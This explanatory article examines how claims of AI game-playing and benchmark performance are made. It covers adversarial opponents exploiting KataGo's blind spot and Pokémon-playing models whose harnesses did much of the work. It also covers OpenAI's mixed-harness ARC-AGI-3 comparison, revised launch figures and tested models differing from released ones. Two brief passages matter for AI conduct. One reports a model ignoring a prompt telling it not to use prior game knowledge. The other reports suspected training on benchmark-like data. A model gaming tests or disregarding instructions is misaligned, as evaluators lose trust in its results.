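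*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a retrained opponent won 65% of games against KataGo's December 2023 network at 4,096 visits. In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from the newer attacks to the training data. Another opponent, which aims for a larger, oblong ring, then won 56% of its games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits.

Those results date from June 2024, and later networks may be harder to beat. The repairs had helped by then, since attackers won less often than against the original KataGo and had to keep retraining. Wang and colleagues think that with much more training of this kind, attacks could require too much computation to be practical. But in each round up to mid-2024, KataGo became resistant to the attack it had seen but remained vulnerable to a variation on it, whereas a person who understood why a ring of stones was in danger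 would recognize the same danger in an oblong ring.

### Which human is "human-level"?

OpenAI picked the reigning champions as its baseline, and DeepMind's *Nature* study used the whole ranked population of a server. Research on Atari video games settled on a much weaker human. The usual measure there places random play at 0% and a human tester at 100%:

score = 100% × (agent − random) / (tester − random)

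Researchers have called agents superhuman when they scored above 100%. Toromanoff and colleagues (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, put human world records for 58 games on the same scale, and the median record was about 4,400%. Rainbow, a well-known agent, had a median of about 200%.

In a hypothetical game, random play earns 100 points, the tester earns 1,100 and the record holder earns 44,100. If random play counts as 0% and the tester as 100%, an agent that earns 2,100 points scores 200%, and its developers could announce that it is twice as good as a human. If the record holder counts as 100% instead, the same agent scores about 4.5%.

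The practice continued after it was criticized. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) disputes a 2020 claim of superhuman performance based on beating the usual baseline in all 57 games of the standard set. It recommends that developers compare agents with world records instead.

World records are a severe baseline because a record is the best of many attempts by dedicated players, while researchers usually report an agent's average. Most people could not come near a record in any of these games. An agent at 200% does play better than the human tester. "Human-level" is an acceptable description if the developer says which human and how much that person had practised.

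### From winning to understanding

Beating champions does not prove that a program understands the game. "Understand" is vague, but it should at least mean that the program can apply what it has learned to positions that are unusual but not especially difficult. KataGo fails that test for ring-shaped groups, though it handles other captures superbly. Wang and colleagues compared positions that differed by a single stone, one with a complete ring and one without, and found that the network's internal activity diverged sharply in only a few places. This suggests a specific gap in what KataGo has learned.

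Some evidence suggests that OpenAI's Dota program had learned more than a fixed routine for beating one kind of opponent. OpenAI added outputs to the program that predicted where a hero would be six seconds later, so the network evidently contained information about what would happen next. The program could also play alongside human teammates, although it had trained only with copies of itself.

Beating champions is much weaker evidence that a program can do other tasks. OpenAI Five could not play 100 of Dota 2's heroes, and AlphaStar needed a separate network for each of StarCraft II's three races. Neither could do anything outside its game, unlike the language models that people later used to play Pokémon.

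The companies mostly claimed instead that their training methods would work elsewhere, and this claim held up better. OpenAI used the same training system to teach a robotic hand to turn a block. It also trained a second Dota program from scratch in two months, which won over 98% of its games against the version that had beaten OG. But both relied on simulators that could run an enormous amount of practice, and many real tasks have no such simulator.

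Defenders of these programs can fairly reply that their average strength was real and that humans have blind spots too. OpenAI describes a 2017 match in which one of its testers surprised Arteezy, a top professional, with a strategy learned from the bot, although Arteezy was the stronger player and led throughout. KataGo also faced a harsher test than any human champion has. Nobody can make a frozen copy of a Go professional and train an opponent against it on the equivalent of one graphics processor running for six years, but doing so might well expose a serious weakness. Go players, including professionals, had used KataGo since 2019 to practise and analyse games, apparently without anyone exploiting its weakness before Wang and colleagues did.

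A professional who lost to a ring would look out for rings in later games, but KataGo lost 973 games out of 1,000 to the same opponent because its network does not change between games. Korzekwa notes that StarCraft players do not win professional tournaments by getting an opponent to make the same obvious mistake over and over.

How much this weakness matters depends on whether someone is trying to exploit it. A student who wants a game reviewed can trust KataGo's judgment nearly all the time, since neither player was trying to confuse it. A website that had offered a cash prize for beating KataGo would probably have lost the money soon after the method became public.

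## Language models that finish Pokémon games

In early 2025, streams on the site Twitch began showing general-purpose language models trying to finish Pokémon games from the 1990s. The player explores a fictional region, catches creatures and trains them to fight. They must beat eight gym leaders, each of whom awards a badge, before facing the champion.

Pokémon became a public test of language models for practical reasons. Battles are turn-based, so a slow model has time to respond. A person needs about 25 hours to finish the game, so a model has to stick to a plan through thousands of moves. Anyone can follow its progress by counting badges. The game is harder for a language model than it looks, because the model must first work out what the pixels on the screen mean, as the games researcher Julian Togelius points out in NYU Tandon's *AI models compete in classic Pokémon game challenge*.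 In 2025 the models were so bad at this that their harnesses did much of it for them.

### Claude and Gemini with different equipment

Anthropic promoted the test when it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and one of its employees, David Hershey, ran a stream of Claude playing Pokémon Red. In March 2025 Joel Zhang, a developer with no connection to Google, started a stream of Gemini 2.5 Pro playing Pokémon Blue, a nearly identical game. By mid-April Gemini had got almost twice as far as Claude in about a third as many actions (68,000 versus 215,000).

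Google employees publicized Gemini's lead over Claude. Julian Bradshaw's *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* (2025) replied that nobody could tell whether Gemini was better, because the two models had different harnesses. The table combines Bradshaw's account with Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025), which covers the stream, and a comparison in *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026).

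| | Claude, Pokémon Red | Gemini, Pokémon Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | Yes, with a grid drawn over it | Yes, with some data drawn over it |
| Data from the game's memory | Location, walkable squares, condition of the team | Positions of objects, type of each square, whether it is passable |
| Text map | None | Filled in as Gemini explored, with a count of visits to each square |
| Path-finding | A tool that walked to a chosen square on the screen | A second copy of Gemini that planned routes across the explored map |
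| Notes | Summaries and files | Summaries, a list of goals, markers on the map |
| Changes | Mostly before the stream and between models | Throughout the first run, none in the second |

The text map and the path-finder were probably Gemini's biggest advantages. Claude's tool could reach only squares on the screen, so Claude had to work out for itself how to get around a large obstacle. Gemini had been stuck in a maze and got through only after Zhang added the path-finder on April 14. Bradshaw reports that Zhang had also tried telling Gemini to stay on the right floor, but that it left anyway.

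Zhang was open about this. On his page *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), he asks viewers, "Please don't consider this a benchmark for how well an LLM can play Pokémon." He explained that Claude's harness had many shortcomings and that he wanted to see how far Gemini could get with the right tools. He denied giving it walkthroughs. He said the closest he came was telling Gemini to talk to one character twice because of a bug in the game.

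### Half the time, with a finished harness

Gemini finished Pokémon Blue on May 2, 2025, after 813 hours. Zhang then started a second run, which took 406.5 hours and which Google calls fully autonomous. The second run is better evidence than the first because the harness stayed fixed throughout. But Zhang had designed that harness by watching Gemini fail at the same game, which is like tuning an agent on the questions used for its reported score.

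For example, Zhang added a helper for the boulder puzzles in Victory Road, a cave near the end of the game where the player has to push boulders onto switches. Gemini had solved two of the four puzzles unaided, then slowed down on the third and fourth. The helper was another copy of Gemini with a prompt that explained how boulders move and how to check a solution, and it solved some of the hardest puzzles at the first attempt. Gemini still did the reasoning and, according to Google, wrote most of the prompt, but a person had noticed that it was struggling and decided what kind of help it needed. The second run had the helper from the start, so neither run shows that Gemini could have finished the cave without it.

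For part of the game, Zhang also removed the screenshots. Gemini played about as well without them, because the harness already supplied the information it needed as text. The stream was therefore good evidence that Gemini could pursue a long series of goals, but almost no evidence that it could navigate using images.

The choice of model, as well as the harness, had a strong effect on performance. When Google compared Gemini models in the same harness, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash could not plan routes as long as those 2.5 Pro found, and it often failed at simpler ones.

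Two other tests compared models from different companies under more equal conditions. In *Orak* (2025), a benchmark of video games, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83.3 on Pokémon Red, Claude 3.7 scored 63.9 and GPT-4o scored 38.9. OpenAI's o3-mini scored zero, partly because it kept walking down the screen to reach an exit that was probably elsewhere. In *Research Notes* (2025), an anonymous developer ran Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 in nearly the same harness and was not convinced that Gemini was meaningfully better than Claude. All three usually began by mistaking a bed or a plant for the stairs and walking to it. Gemini may well have been the better player in 2025, but the gap between the two streams does not measure how much better it was.

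### The PokéAgent Challenge

Karten and colleagues aimed to replace such comparisons with a standard test. They ran a competition at NeurIPS 2025, a large AI conference, in which agents played Pokémon Emerald as far as the first gym leader, Roxanne. The route had 15 milestones, and the game kept running while an agent decided what to do.

Leading models without a harness completed effectively 0% of the route. They wandered, repeated actions that had failed, or got stuck in conversations. Coding harnesses, such as Claude Code, gave the same models tools for the game, but the agents lost track of where they were in the story. Six of the 22 teams with valid entries finished.

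| Player | Time to beat Roxanne |
|---|---|
| Expert human speedrunner | 18 min |
| Heatz, the winning team | 40 min |
| Hamburg PokéRunners, second place | 1 h 15 min |
| Average human | 1 h 22 min |
| Best team relying on a language model alone | 1 h 29 min |
| Gemini 3 Flash in the organizers' harness | About 2 h 24 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the organizers' harness | 6 h 25 min to 20 h 45 min |

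The top two teams had trained neural networks specifically for this route. Heatz first had a language model divide the route into small goals and write a script for each. A neural network learned to imitate the scripts, then improved on them through practice by finding shorter paths and skipping unnecessary battles. The resulting network plays the opening of Pokémon Emerald extremely well, but there is no reason to expect it to manage any other game.

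Ranking by time also favours networks that react quickly over models that reason before acting. Heatz, which used specialized training, was clearly faster than the team Deepest, which used Gemini 2.5 Flash with a good harness. Deepest took more than two hours but needed only 649 actions, compared with 1,608 for Heatz.

Karten and colleagues concluded in March 2026 that models could make no progress without a harness for perception, memory and planning. Within months, there was evidence that a newer model could make progress with much less support.

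### Fable 5 and the "minimal" harness

In May 2026, *A Year Late, Claude Finally Beats Pokémon* reported that Claude Opus 4.7 had finished Pokémon Red. Its harness had also changed, so it was unclear how much of the improvement came from the model.

The following month, when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it announced that the model had beaten Pokémon FireRed, a 2004 remake of Red, with a "minimal, vision-only harness". It said earlier Claude models had struggled with the game even with extra tools. In the caption to a time-lapse video of the run, Anthropic added that it had given the model only raw screenshots, with "no maps, navigation aids, or extra game-state information".

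Anthropic did not publish the harness, the number of attempts, the number of steps or the cost. Readers need that kind of detail to check a "vision-only" claim. The software developer Qingze Hu examined nine well-known public harnesses for Pokémon and found that some advertised play from the screen alone but read the character's coordinates from the game's memory, and that one never sent the screenshot to the model.

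Hu then attempted a replication, described in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased on the Fable 5 launch page* (2026). Each turn, Hu's harness sent Fable 5 one screenshot and the model's own notes, and Fable 5 replied with a few button presses. Every 20 turns, the model wrote a summary that replaced the record of what had happened. The harness provided no map, path-finder or data from the game's memory. Its prompt included some general advice, such as trying another direction after several failures, and an instruction not to rely on prior knowledge of Pokémon games.

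On July 13, 2026, Fable 5 won the first badge after 1,785 turns, at a cost of $65.40. The run reached Hu's limit of 2,000 turns after nearly seven hours, at a total cost of $73.50. By then the character was on the road to the next town with a team of three. Hu published the code, the transcript and every screenshot.

This confirms an important part of Anthropic's claim. Fable 5 can get through the opening of FireRed from screenshots with very little help, which no model in the PokéAgent study had managed in Emerald. Hu argues that the conditions were at least as hard as Anthropic's, since the game was a Chinese fan translation and did not pause while the model was thinking. That is plausible, but nobody outside Anthropic can compare the two harnesses. The result comes from a single run, so it is weak evidence of how often Fable 5 would succeed.

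Hu extrapolates to the other seven badges, calling finishing the game a question of budget and estimating that it would take tens of thousands of turns and cost in the low thousands of dollars. Hu's figures are inconsistent. The run advanced the game's clock by about 19 minutes, and at that rate a 25-hour game would take about 158,000 turns and cost about $5,800. In a later article, Hu puts the same run at roughly 10% of the main story, which implies 20,000 turns and $735 for the whole game.

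More money would not help if the model got stuck for good. Claude 3.7 had also won badges before it got stuck in a loop. According to *Research Notes*, it entered a cave, got lost and dug its way back to the start more than 100 times. The evidence for the full game is still Anthropic's statement and time-lapse, though Hu's run makes them easier to believe.

### An item the game had not mentioned

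Hu was about to publish a simple success story, but then read the transcript. At turn 78, just after choosing its first Pokémon, Fable 5 wrote in its notes that its rival would pick Charmander and start a battle, and that it should then go to Viridian City, collect Oak's Parcel from the shop and take it back to Professor Oak. The game had not yet mentioned the parcel, which a shopkeeper handed over at turn 219.

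The name can only have come from training data. People have written guides, wikis and forum posts about FireRed for two decades. The game on the screen was in Chinese, but the notes were full of English place names such as Viridian and Pewter. Telling the model to ignore its knowledge of Pokémon did not stop it from writing down the route in advance.

None of this contradicts Anthropic's claim. A person who knew FireRed by heart would still have to find the doors, read the menus and win the battles, and Fable 5 did those things from screenshots. But the model did not have to discover where to go or why, which is a large part of playing an unfamiliar game. Some press coverage encouraged the impression that it did have to. ThePrint reported that the model had no access to "maps, guides, or game-state information", but Anthropic had not mentioned guides, and Fable 5 had evidently already learned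 their contents.

Remembered knowledge can also hurt a model's play. Gemini spent many hours of its Pokémon Blue run looking for tea to give to a thirsty guard. The tea exists only in the remakes, and in Blue the guard wants a drink from a vending machine. For the second run, Zhang told the model to play as a complete newcomer. Google thinks this prevented some mistakes but may have kept Gemini from using helpful knowledge at a few critical points.

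Memory also does not explain everything the models did. Zhang's harness limited how fast Gemini could press buttons, which once trapped its character on a slope that an ordinary player could have left. No guide could have described this problem, because it existed only in Zhang's harness. After four hours of failed attempts, Gemini escaped by using a move that flies the player to another town.

### Games without a guide

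If memory explains much of the success in FireRed, the same model should do worse in games it remembers less well. Hu tried Fable 5 on Pokémon Crystal, also in Chinese, and the model failed to get past the first road in three attempts. In its notes, it named the right destinations but gave much less detail than it had for FireRed.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because the three attempts lasted only 763 turns in total, or about 250 each, before Hu's credits ran out. In FireRed, the model took about 700 turns to get from its last battle in Viridian Forest to the next city, so someone who stopped watching after 250 of those turns would have thought it was stuck there too.

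In August 2026 Fable 5 played Pokémon Sapphire, another well-documented game. Hu (2026) reports in *Fable 5 Plays Pokémon Sapphire Vision-Only* that the model won the first badge at about turn 1,110 and again wrote down much of the route beforehand. Throughout its notes, it called the game Ruby, which is Sapphire's sister edition. Hu attributes the faster progress to two changes in the harness that gave the model more freedom over its notes and its button presses. Because there was only one run of each game, luck or an easier route could also explain the faster progress.

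In Sapphire, Fable 5 reached and defeated the gym leader Roxanne, whom the PokéAgent competitors had to beat in Emerald, a later version of the same game. Its harness provided little more than screenshots and notes. Based on the run's average pace, this took about four hours, much longer than an average human would take.

The most informative test so far used a game that Fable 5 could hardly have read about. Pokémon Team Rocket Edition is a fan-made modification of FireRed with a new story, released in January 2026. In *The Brave Wanderer*, Hu describes giving Fable 5 another 2,000 turns under the same rules. Hu estimates that the model got through 40 to 60 minutes of human play, compared with two and a half to three hours in FireRed. The run also cost more, at $113.44, and the word "blocked" appeared 905 times in the model's transcript, up from 264.

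Fable 5 lost a battle, wrote a plan for a rematch, trained its team and won. It also worked out that it could cross light blue water but not dark blue. Its main difficulty was navigation. At turn 456 it stood in front of a building that it said looked like a Pokémon Center, where players heal their teams, but it walked on. More than 1,100 turns later a character sent it to that building, but it could not find it again.

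*GameBoyWorlds* (Ashok, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in knowledge. Leading models answered questions about Pokémon Red almost perfectly, but got fewer than 30% right when asked how to progress through two little-known fan-made games. An agent with an elaborate harness did not obtain even its first Pokémon in either game. The models named in the study are mostly cheaper ones, such as GPT-5-Mini, so the results do not show how Fable 5 would have performed. A different harness might also have helped, because harnesses affect scores on unfamiliar games too, including GPT-6 Astra's scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark.

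The article acknowledges a weakness in Hu's comparison. Team Rocket Edition opens in a warehouse maze that is much harder to navigate than the village at the start of FireRed, so a player with no memory of either game would probably also be slower in it. Hu next plans to test the model on FireRed with a rearranged map. The graphics and rules would stay the same, but a model that followed the route it remembered would go the wrong way.

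## GPT-6 Astra and the two scores on ARC-AGI-3

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra and announced a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. The best models had scored below 1% in March. The test games have no published guides, so a model can't recall the route as Fable 5 did in Pokémon FireRed. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that makes the benchmark, ran the test itself and got the same 99.9%. It also ran Astra with a second harness and got 62.7%.

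### Games without instructions

An ARC-AGI-3 game is a series of levels played on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured squares. The player has up to five keys, an undo button and, in some games, a pointer for clicking on squares. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. Nothing changes until the player acts, so fast reactions don't help. ARC Prize's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), says the designers avoided letters, numbers and recognizable pictures, and tried to make every game unlike existing video games and unlike the others in the set. The first level is an easy tutorial, and later levels require the player to combine what they have learned.

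For a human baseline, ARC Prize paid members of the public to play at a testing center in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game, and a game qualified only if at least two of them finished it. ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two of ten people finished each game, not that a typical person can finish them all.

The score depends on how many actions the player needs. For each level, ARC Prize ranks the people who finished it and takes the action count of someone near the middle (the third best of five, for example). If that person needed h actions and the agent needed a, then

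level score = (h / a)²

with a cap at 115%. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline earns 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many earns 1%. An unfinished level earns nothing. Later levels count for more: in a game of five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the fifth a weight of 5, so an agent that gets stuck on the last one can earn at most 10/15 of the points. The benchmark score is the average over all games. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking and calculating are free.

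An agent could score about 63% by finishing every level with 26% more actions than the baseline, or by matching the baseline on 63% of the levels by weight and failing the rest, so Astra's score of 62.7% doesn't mean that it solved 62.7% of the games. Its result is probably closer to the second case, because ARC Prize observes that leading models play about as efficiently as people once they have worked out a game.

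A score of 100% is also well above what the average person scores. The baseline leaves out everyone who gave up on a level. OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI benefits from a low figure, but the scoring rule makes 48% plausible. ARC Prize has relaxed the baseline since the launch. In March, it was the performance of the second-best of the ten players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

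ARC Prize divides the games into three sets. Anyone can play the 25 public games. ARC Prize tests commercial models on 55 "semi-private" games and keeps another 55 fully private for a prize competition. The semi-private games are less secure because ARC Prize has to send them to a company's servers to test its model, although the companies agree not to retain them. The official leaderboard excludes scores on the public games. To show why, ARC Prize released a program that gets 100% on them by replaying human moves.

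### One model, two harnesses

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the following results for the semi-private games. The reasoning effort setting controls how much the model thinks before it replies.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness (nearest $100) | Cost, Provider Adapter (nearest $100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
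| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The harnesses differ in what information from earlier requests they send back to the model. A language model keeps nothing between requests, and a game can take hundreds of them, so the harness has to resend whatever the model needs. The model also produces reasoning before it replies, which the user does not see.

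The Standard harness gives the model its earlier moves and any notes it wrote in its visible replies, but discards its private reasoning after every move. According to OpenAI's July description, the harness also drops the oldest messages once the history passes 175,000 characters. One screen has 4,096 squares, so the history can hold about 40 screens at most.

The Provider Adapter uses two features of OpenAI's developer API. The first preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next. The second, called compaction, condenses a history that has grown too long, whereas the Standard harness cuts off the beginning.

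Suppose a model takes 20 moves to work out that a lever turns a bridge, and forms the hypothesis that a second lever does the same. With the adapter, that hypothesis is still available on the next move. With the Standard harness, it is available only if the model wrote it down. Otherwise, the model must form it again from the record of moves. Fifty moves later, the screens that showed what the first lever does are also gone.

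Starting over is slow and expensive. On the games that Astra solved with both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens, the units of text that companies charge for. Across all runs, the adapter was about 3.7 times faster.

Lost reasoning may be only part of the explanation, though. With reasoning effort set to none, there should be little private reasoning to preserve, yet the adapter still raised Astra's score from 35.2% to 96.7%. Compaction may account for much of that increase, but the published results don't separate its effect from that of preserving reasoning.

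Each score comes from a single run, so small differences between the rows mean little. Even a large difference can be puzzling. With the Standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as with low reasoning. But Astra scored more than 35 points higher with the adapter at every setting, and chance is unlikely to explain that.

### How 99.9% came to be compared with 7.8%

The ARC-AGI-3 row of a table in OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists 99.9% for Astra, 7.8% for OpenAI's previous model (GPT-5.6 Sol) and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Astra's score comes from the Provider Adapter and the other two from the Standard harness.

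In a footnote to Astra's score, OpenAI disclosed that it had used its own harness, which "changes two settings to better match real-world performance". OpenAI did not mention in the footnote that the other models had played without those settings, or that Astra scored 62.7% without them. Many news outlets repeated the comparison, including TNW, which later acknowledged doing so in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

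In the like-for-like comparison, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%, a gap of 55 points. Nobody has published a score for Sol on the semi-private games with the adapter's settings. The closest figure is the 38.3% that OpenAI measured on the public games in July, which would put Astra about 62 points ahead. Astra was therefore a large improvement with either harness, but the mixed comparison widened its lead to 92 points.

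Five weeks before the launch, OpenAI published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which argues that the official harness severely impaired Sol's performance. On the public games, Sol scored 13.3% with that harness and 38.3% once OpenAI switched on retained reasoning and compaction. OpenAI therefore should not have compared Astra with Sol's 7.8% without warning readers that it was too low.

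In July, The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* also compared scores from different test conditions, setting Sol's 38.3% against Opus 5's 30.2%. Sol had played the public games with OpenAI's settings, while Opus 5 had played the semi-private games with the official harness. Scores on one set can't be reliably converted into scores on the other. ARC Prize's April report describes the private games as much harder than the public ones. Its current testing policy describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones, though Sol did better on the public games.

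### Which harness is fair?

The best argument for the adapter is that it lets a model keep its reasoning from one move to the next, as ARC Prize's human testers could. The Standard harness discards that reasoning after every move, a handicap that no human tester had. OpenAI trains its models to work with retained reasoning and uses it in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent. The features that retain reasoning are documented, and any developer can switch them on.

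ARC Prize largely accepts this. Its co-founder, François Chollet, responded to OpenAI's July article by ruling out harnesses that are "custom-made to solve the benchmark" or contain knowledge of its format. He considered general settings fair if every customer can use them and the tester reports the settings and the cost. As The Decoder noted, this effectively concedes that Sol's official score had put OpenAI at a disadvantage.

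ARC Prize still has good reasons to keep the Standard harness. It treats every company's model the same, whereas each company's adapter is different. ARC Prize also thinks that a future general intelligence should be able to manage with the Standard harness by writing good notes, but this is less convincing because people don't have to meet the same condition. A stronger reason is that everything the Standard harness carries from one move to the next is readable. The adapter preserves reasoning that ARC Prize cannot see, so outsiders have less evidence of how a model reached its plan.

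The gap persists in newer models from both OpenAI and Google. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with an adapter and 70.3% with the Standard harness, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%, respectively. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the Standard harness at 81.2%. The best models' adapter scores are now too close to the ceiling to rank them, but their Standard scores still differ enough to do so.

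The 99.9% is more useful to a developer who wants to know what Astra can do in a product, and the 62.7% to someone comparing companies. Neither score shows whether the games were unfamiliar to the model. OpenAI states that the adapter's settings do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3, but that statement covers only the harness, not what Astra practised on in training. The technical report *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a company could generate huge numbers of similar puzzles and train on them. ARC Prize believes something like this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, by accident or design. Its evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's numbering of colours in its reasoning, although the prompt had mentioned neither the numbering nor the benchmark. ARC Prize has reported no such evidence about Astra, but outsiders can't inspect the training data.

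### ARC Prize's verdict on general intelligence

ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. In the adapter run at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. Before the launch of ARC-AGI-3, its makers expected humans to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could solve the games. They now accept that Astra has passed human level on this measure.

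They nevertheless wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI", because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. They called the result meaningful progress towards generalization. When they released the benchmark, they had warned that a perfect score would not be proof of AGI.

Whether Astra played "efficiently" also depends on whether one counts moves or money. Astra needed fewer moves than people, but the 99.9% run cost about $342 per game. That is about 27 times what ARC Prize paid its human testers, who received about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

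### Claude Opus 5 at 30% and at nearly 100%

Opus 5's scores vary even more than Astra's. It officially scored 30.2% on the semi-private games with the Standard harness. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the same model finished every level with Strands, an open-source toolkit for building agents. That test covered 25 games, the same number as the public set. Strands Agents also reports that Opus 5 scored 100% with Nvidia's harness, AVO. Nvidia's figure presumably comes from the public games as well, since outside researchers can access only those, according to *Schema* (2026).

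The Strands harness saves every screen to a text file and lets Opus 5 search the file and write programs. Opus 5 wrote 734 scripts over the 25 games. Because only moves in the game count, a model with these tools can build a simulation of a game, test plans there without adding to its move count, and then play the best one. ARC Prize's human testers had no computer to program and no scratch pad, a caution that ARC Prize also attaches to its own test of Astra with PRO-LONG, the harness that Strands adapted.

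The 99.95% and 30.16% scores differ in both harness and games, so comparing them can't show how much either contributed to the gap. Strands nevertheless presents the result as a measure of how much ability a model loses without a harness. The published code also includes a part written for ARC-AGI-3, with instructions to the model that include the names of the game's actions, although Strands describes the harness as the one developers use in their products. Under Chollet's distinction, that part would keep the harness off the official leaderboard.

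Zeng, Wang and colleagues used a more generous procedure in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. They first ran Claude Opus 4.8, then ran the stronger Fable 5 on every game where Opus had scored below 80, and kept the better score. They disclosed this and labelled the result as self-reported. Because the result combines scores from both models, a single run of either would not necessarily reach 99%.

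One concern about all these scores is that a harness may work only on games its builders have studied. ARC Prize supports this concern with a test published alongside the benchmark in March 2026, in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 played with and without a harness built at Duke University. On a version of a game called TR87, the model scored 0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. On another game, BP35, it scored 0% either way. The Decoder describes TR87 as a known game and BP35 as an unfamiliar one.

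The technical report supports a weaker reading. It lists three public games that the harness builders worked from, and neither TR87 nor BP35 is among them. If the list is complete, the Duke harness succeeded on one new game and failed on another. That would undermine a claim of general ability, but it would not show that the harness works only on familiar games. The 97.1% score also shows that Opus 4.6 could read the grid and send valid moves, so it did not score zero without a harness because it couldn't see the game.

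Later results suggest that purpose-built systems can handle games their builders have never seen. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs scored 72.56% to win the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition, which uses the fully private games. Alexis Fox, whose team built the Duke harness, won first place for best paper with a method that lets a model search a complete record of its own play.

### Figures that changed after the launch

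OpenAI published its launch post shortly after 2 p.m. on September 3, took it down, and put it back later that afternoon. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies for Fortune and found that several figures had changed. Some changed again the next day.

| Figure | First version | About 5:20 p.m. | September 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, internal hallucination test (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
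| GPT-5.6 Sol, same test | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, internal version of ExploitBench | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5%, under review |

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, and ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. Astra's FrontierMath score stayed at 97.6%, so its lead over Anthropic's model looked twice as large for a few hours.

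OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluation scores vary by a few percentage points with the exact version of the model, the harness and the run, and that it had made fixes so the post would give its best estimates. It could not disclose why it had withdrawn the post, but said the reason had nothing to do with the scores. It also said that Sol's 11.5% on ExploitBench came from a level of reasoning that customers can't buy.

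Chance is a reasonable explanation for the FrontierMath difference. Most of the published percentages fit a test of 41 problems. On such a test, each problem is worth about 2.4 points, so Fable 5.1's drop from 87.8% to 78% would be four problems. Chance is a less convincing explanation for the hallucination rates. The change from 4.2% to 2% is only about two points, but it roughly halves the error rate, which a reader would take as a real difference between models.

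Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two researchers at Stanford, were harsher. They used the word "benchmaxxing", which means rerunning a test under different conditions until the score improves. They also found that Astra's system card, the document in which OpenAI describes its testing, did not give the number of questions in the hallucination test. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI defended OpenAI, saying that scores routinely move in the last hours before a launch because the model version, the harness and the grading are all still changing. Chen suggested that companies should state what changed whenever they revise a published figure.

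The pattern doesn't fit deliberate inflation very well. Sol's higher ExploitBench score made Astra's progress look smaller, and TNW found that two of Anthropic's scores on a health benchmark went up. By September 5, all the figures in the table were back to their original values. But the post showed the altered figures when most people could first open it, and Reuel and Hardy's complaint about the missing details holds regardless of the motive.

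The ARC-AGI-3 score also changed, from 98.6% in the draft that OpenAI sent to journalists to about 99.9% in the published post. These match ARC Prize's adapter results at maximum and high effort respectively, so OpenAI probably just switched to the better run. The post does disclose that its scores are the highest at any effort level.

OpenAI has handled at least one later correction the way Chen proposed. According to the change log of Astra's system card, OpenAI revised the model's results on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, on September 22 because it had misconfigured the earlier tests.

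### Tested versions that the public did not get

Sol's 11.5% was a minor example of a score from a setup that customers could not use. Two cases from 2025 were more serious.

OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, four months before releasing it. ARC Prize tested the announced model on ARC-AGI-1, the series' first benchmark, which consists of static puzzles. It scored 75.7% within ARC Prize's spending limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. ARC Prize tested the released o3 in April 2025, and it scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model, which used less computation and was tuned for chat and other products. Unlike the released model, the December version had trained on the benchmark's public practice puzzles.

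Much the same happened on FrontierMath. OpenAI announced in December 2024 that o3 had solved more than 25% of the problems. Epoch AI, which makes the benchmark, measured about 10% for the released model. Epoch AI used a later version of the problem set and probably less computation, so the change of model may explain only part of the difference. The December scores were real achievements and correctly showed where the field was heading, but they were poor predictors of how the model released in April would perform.

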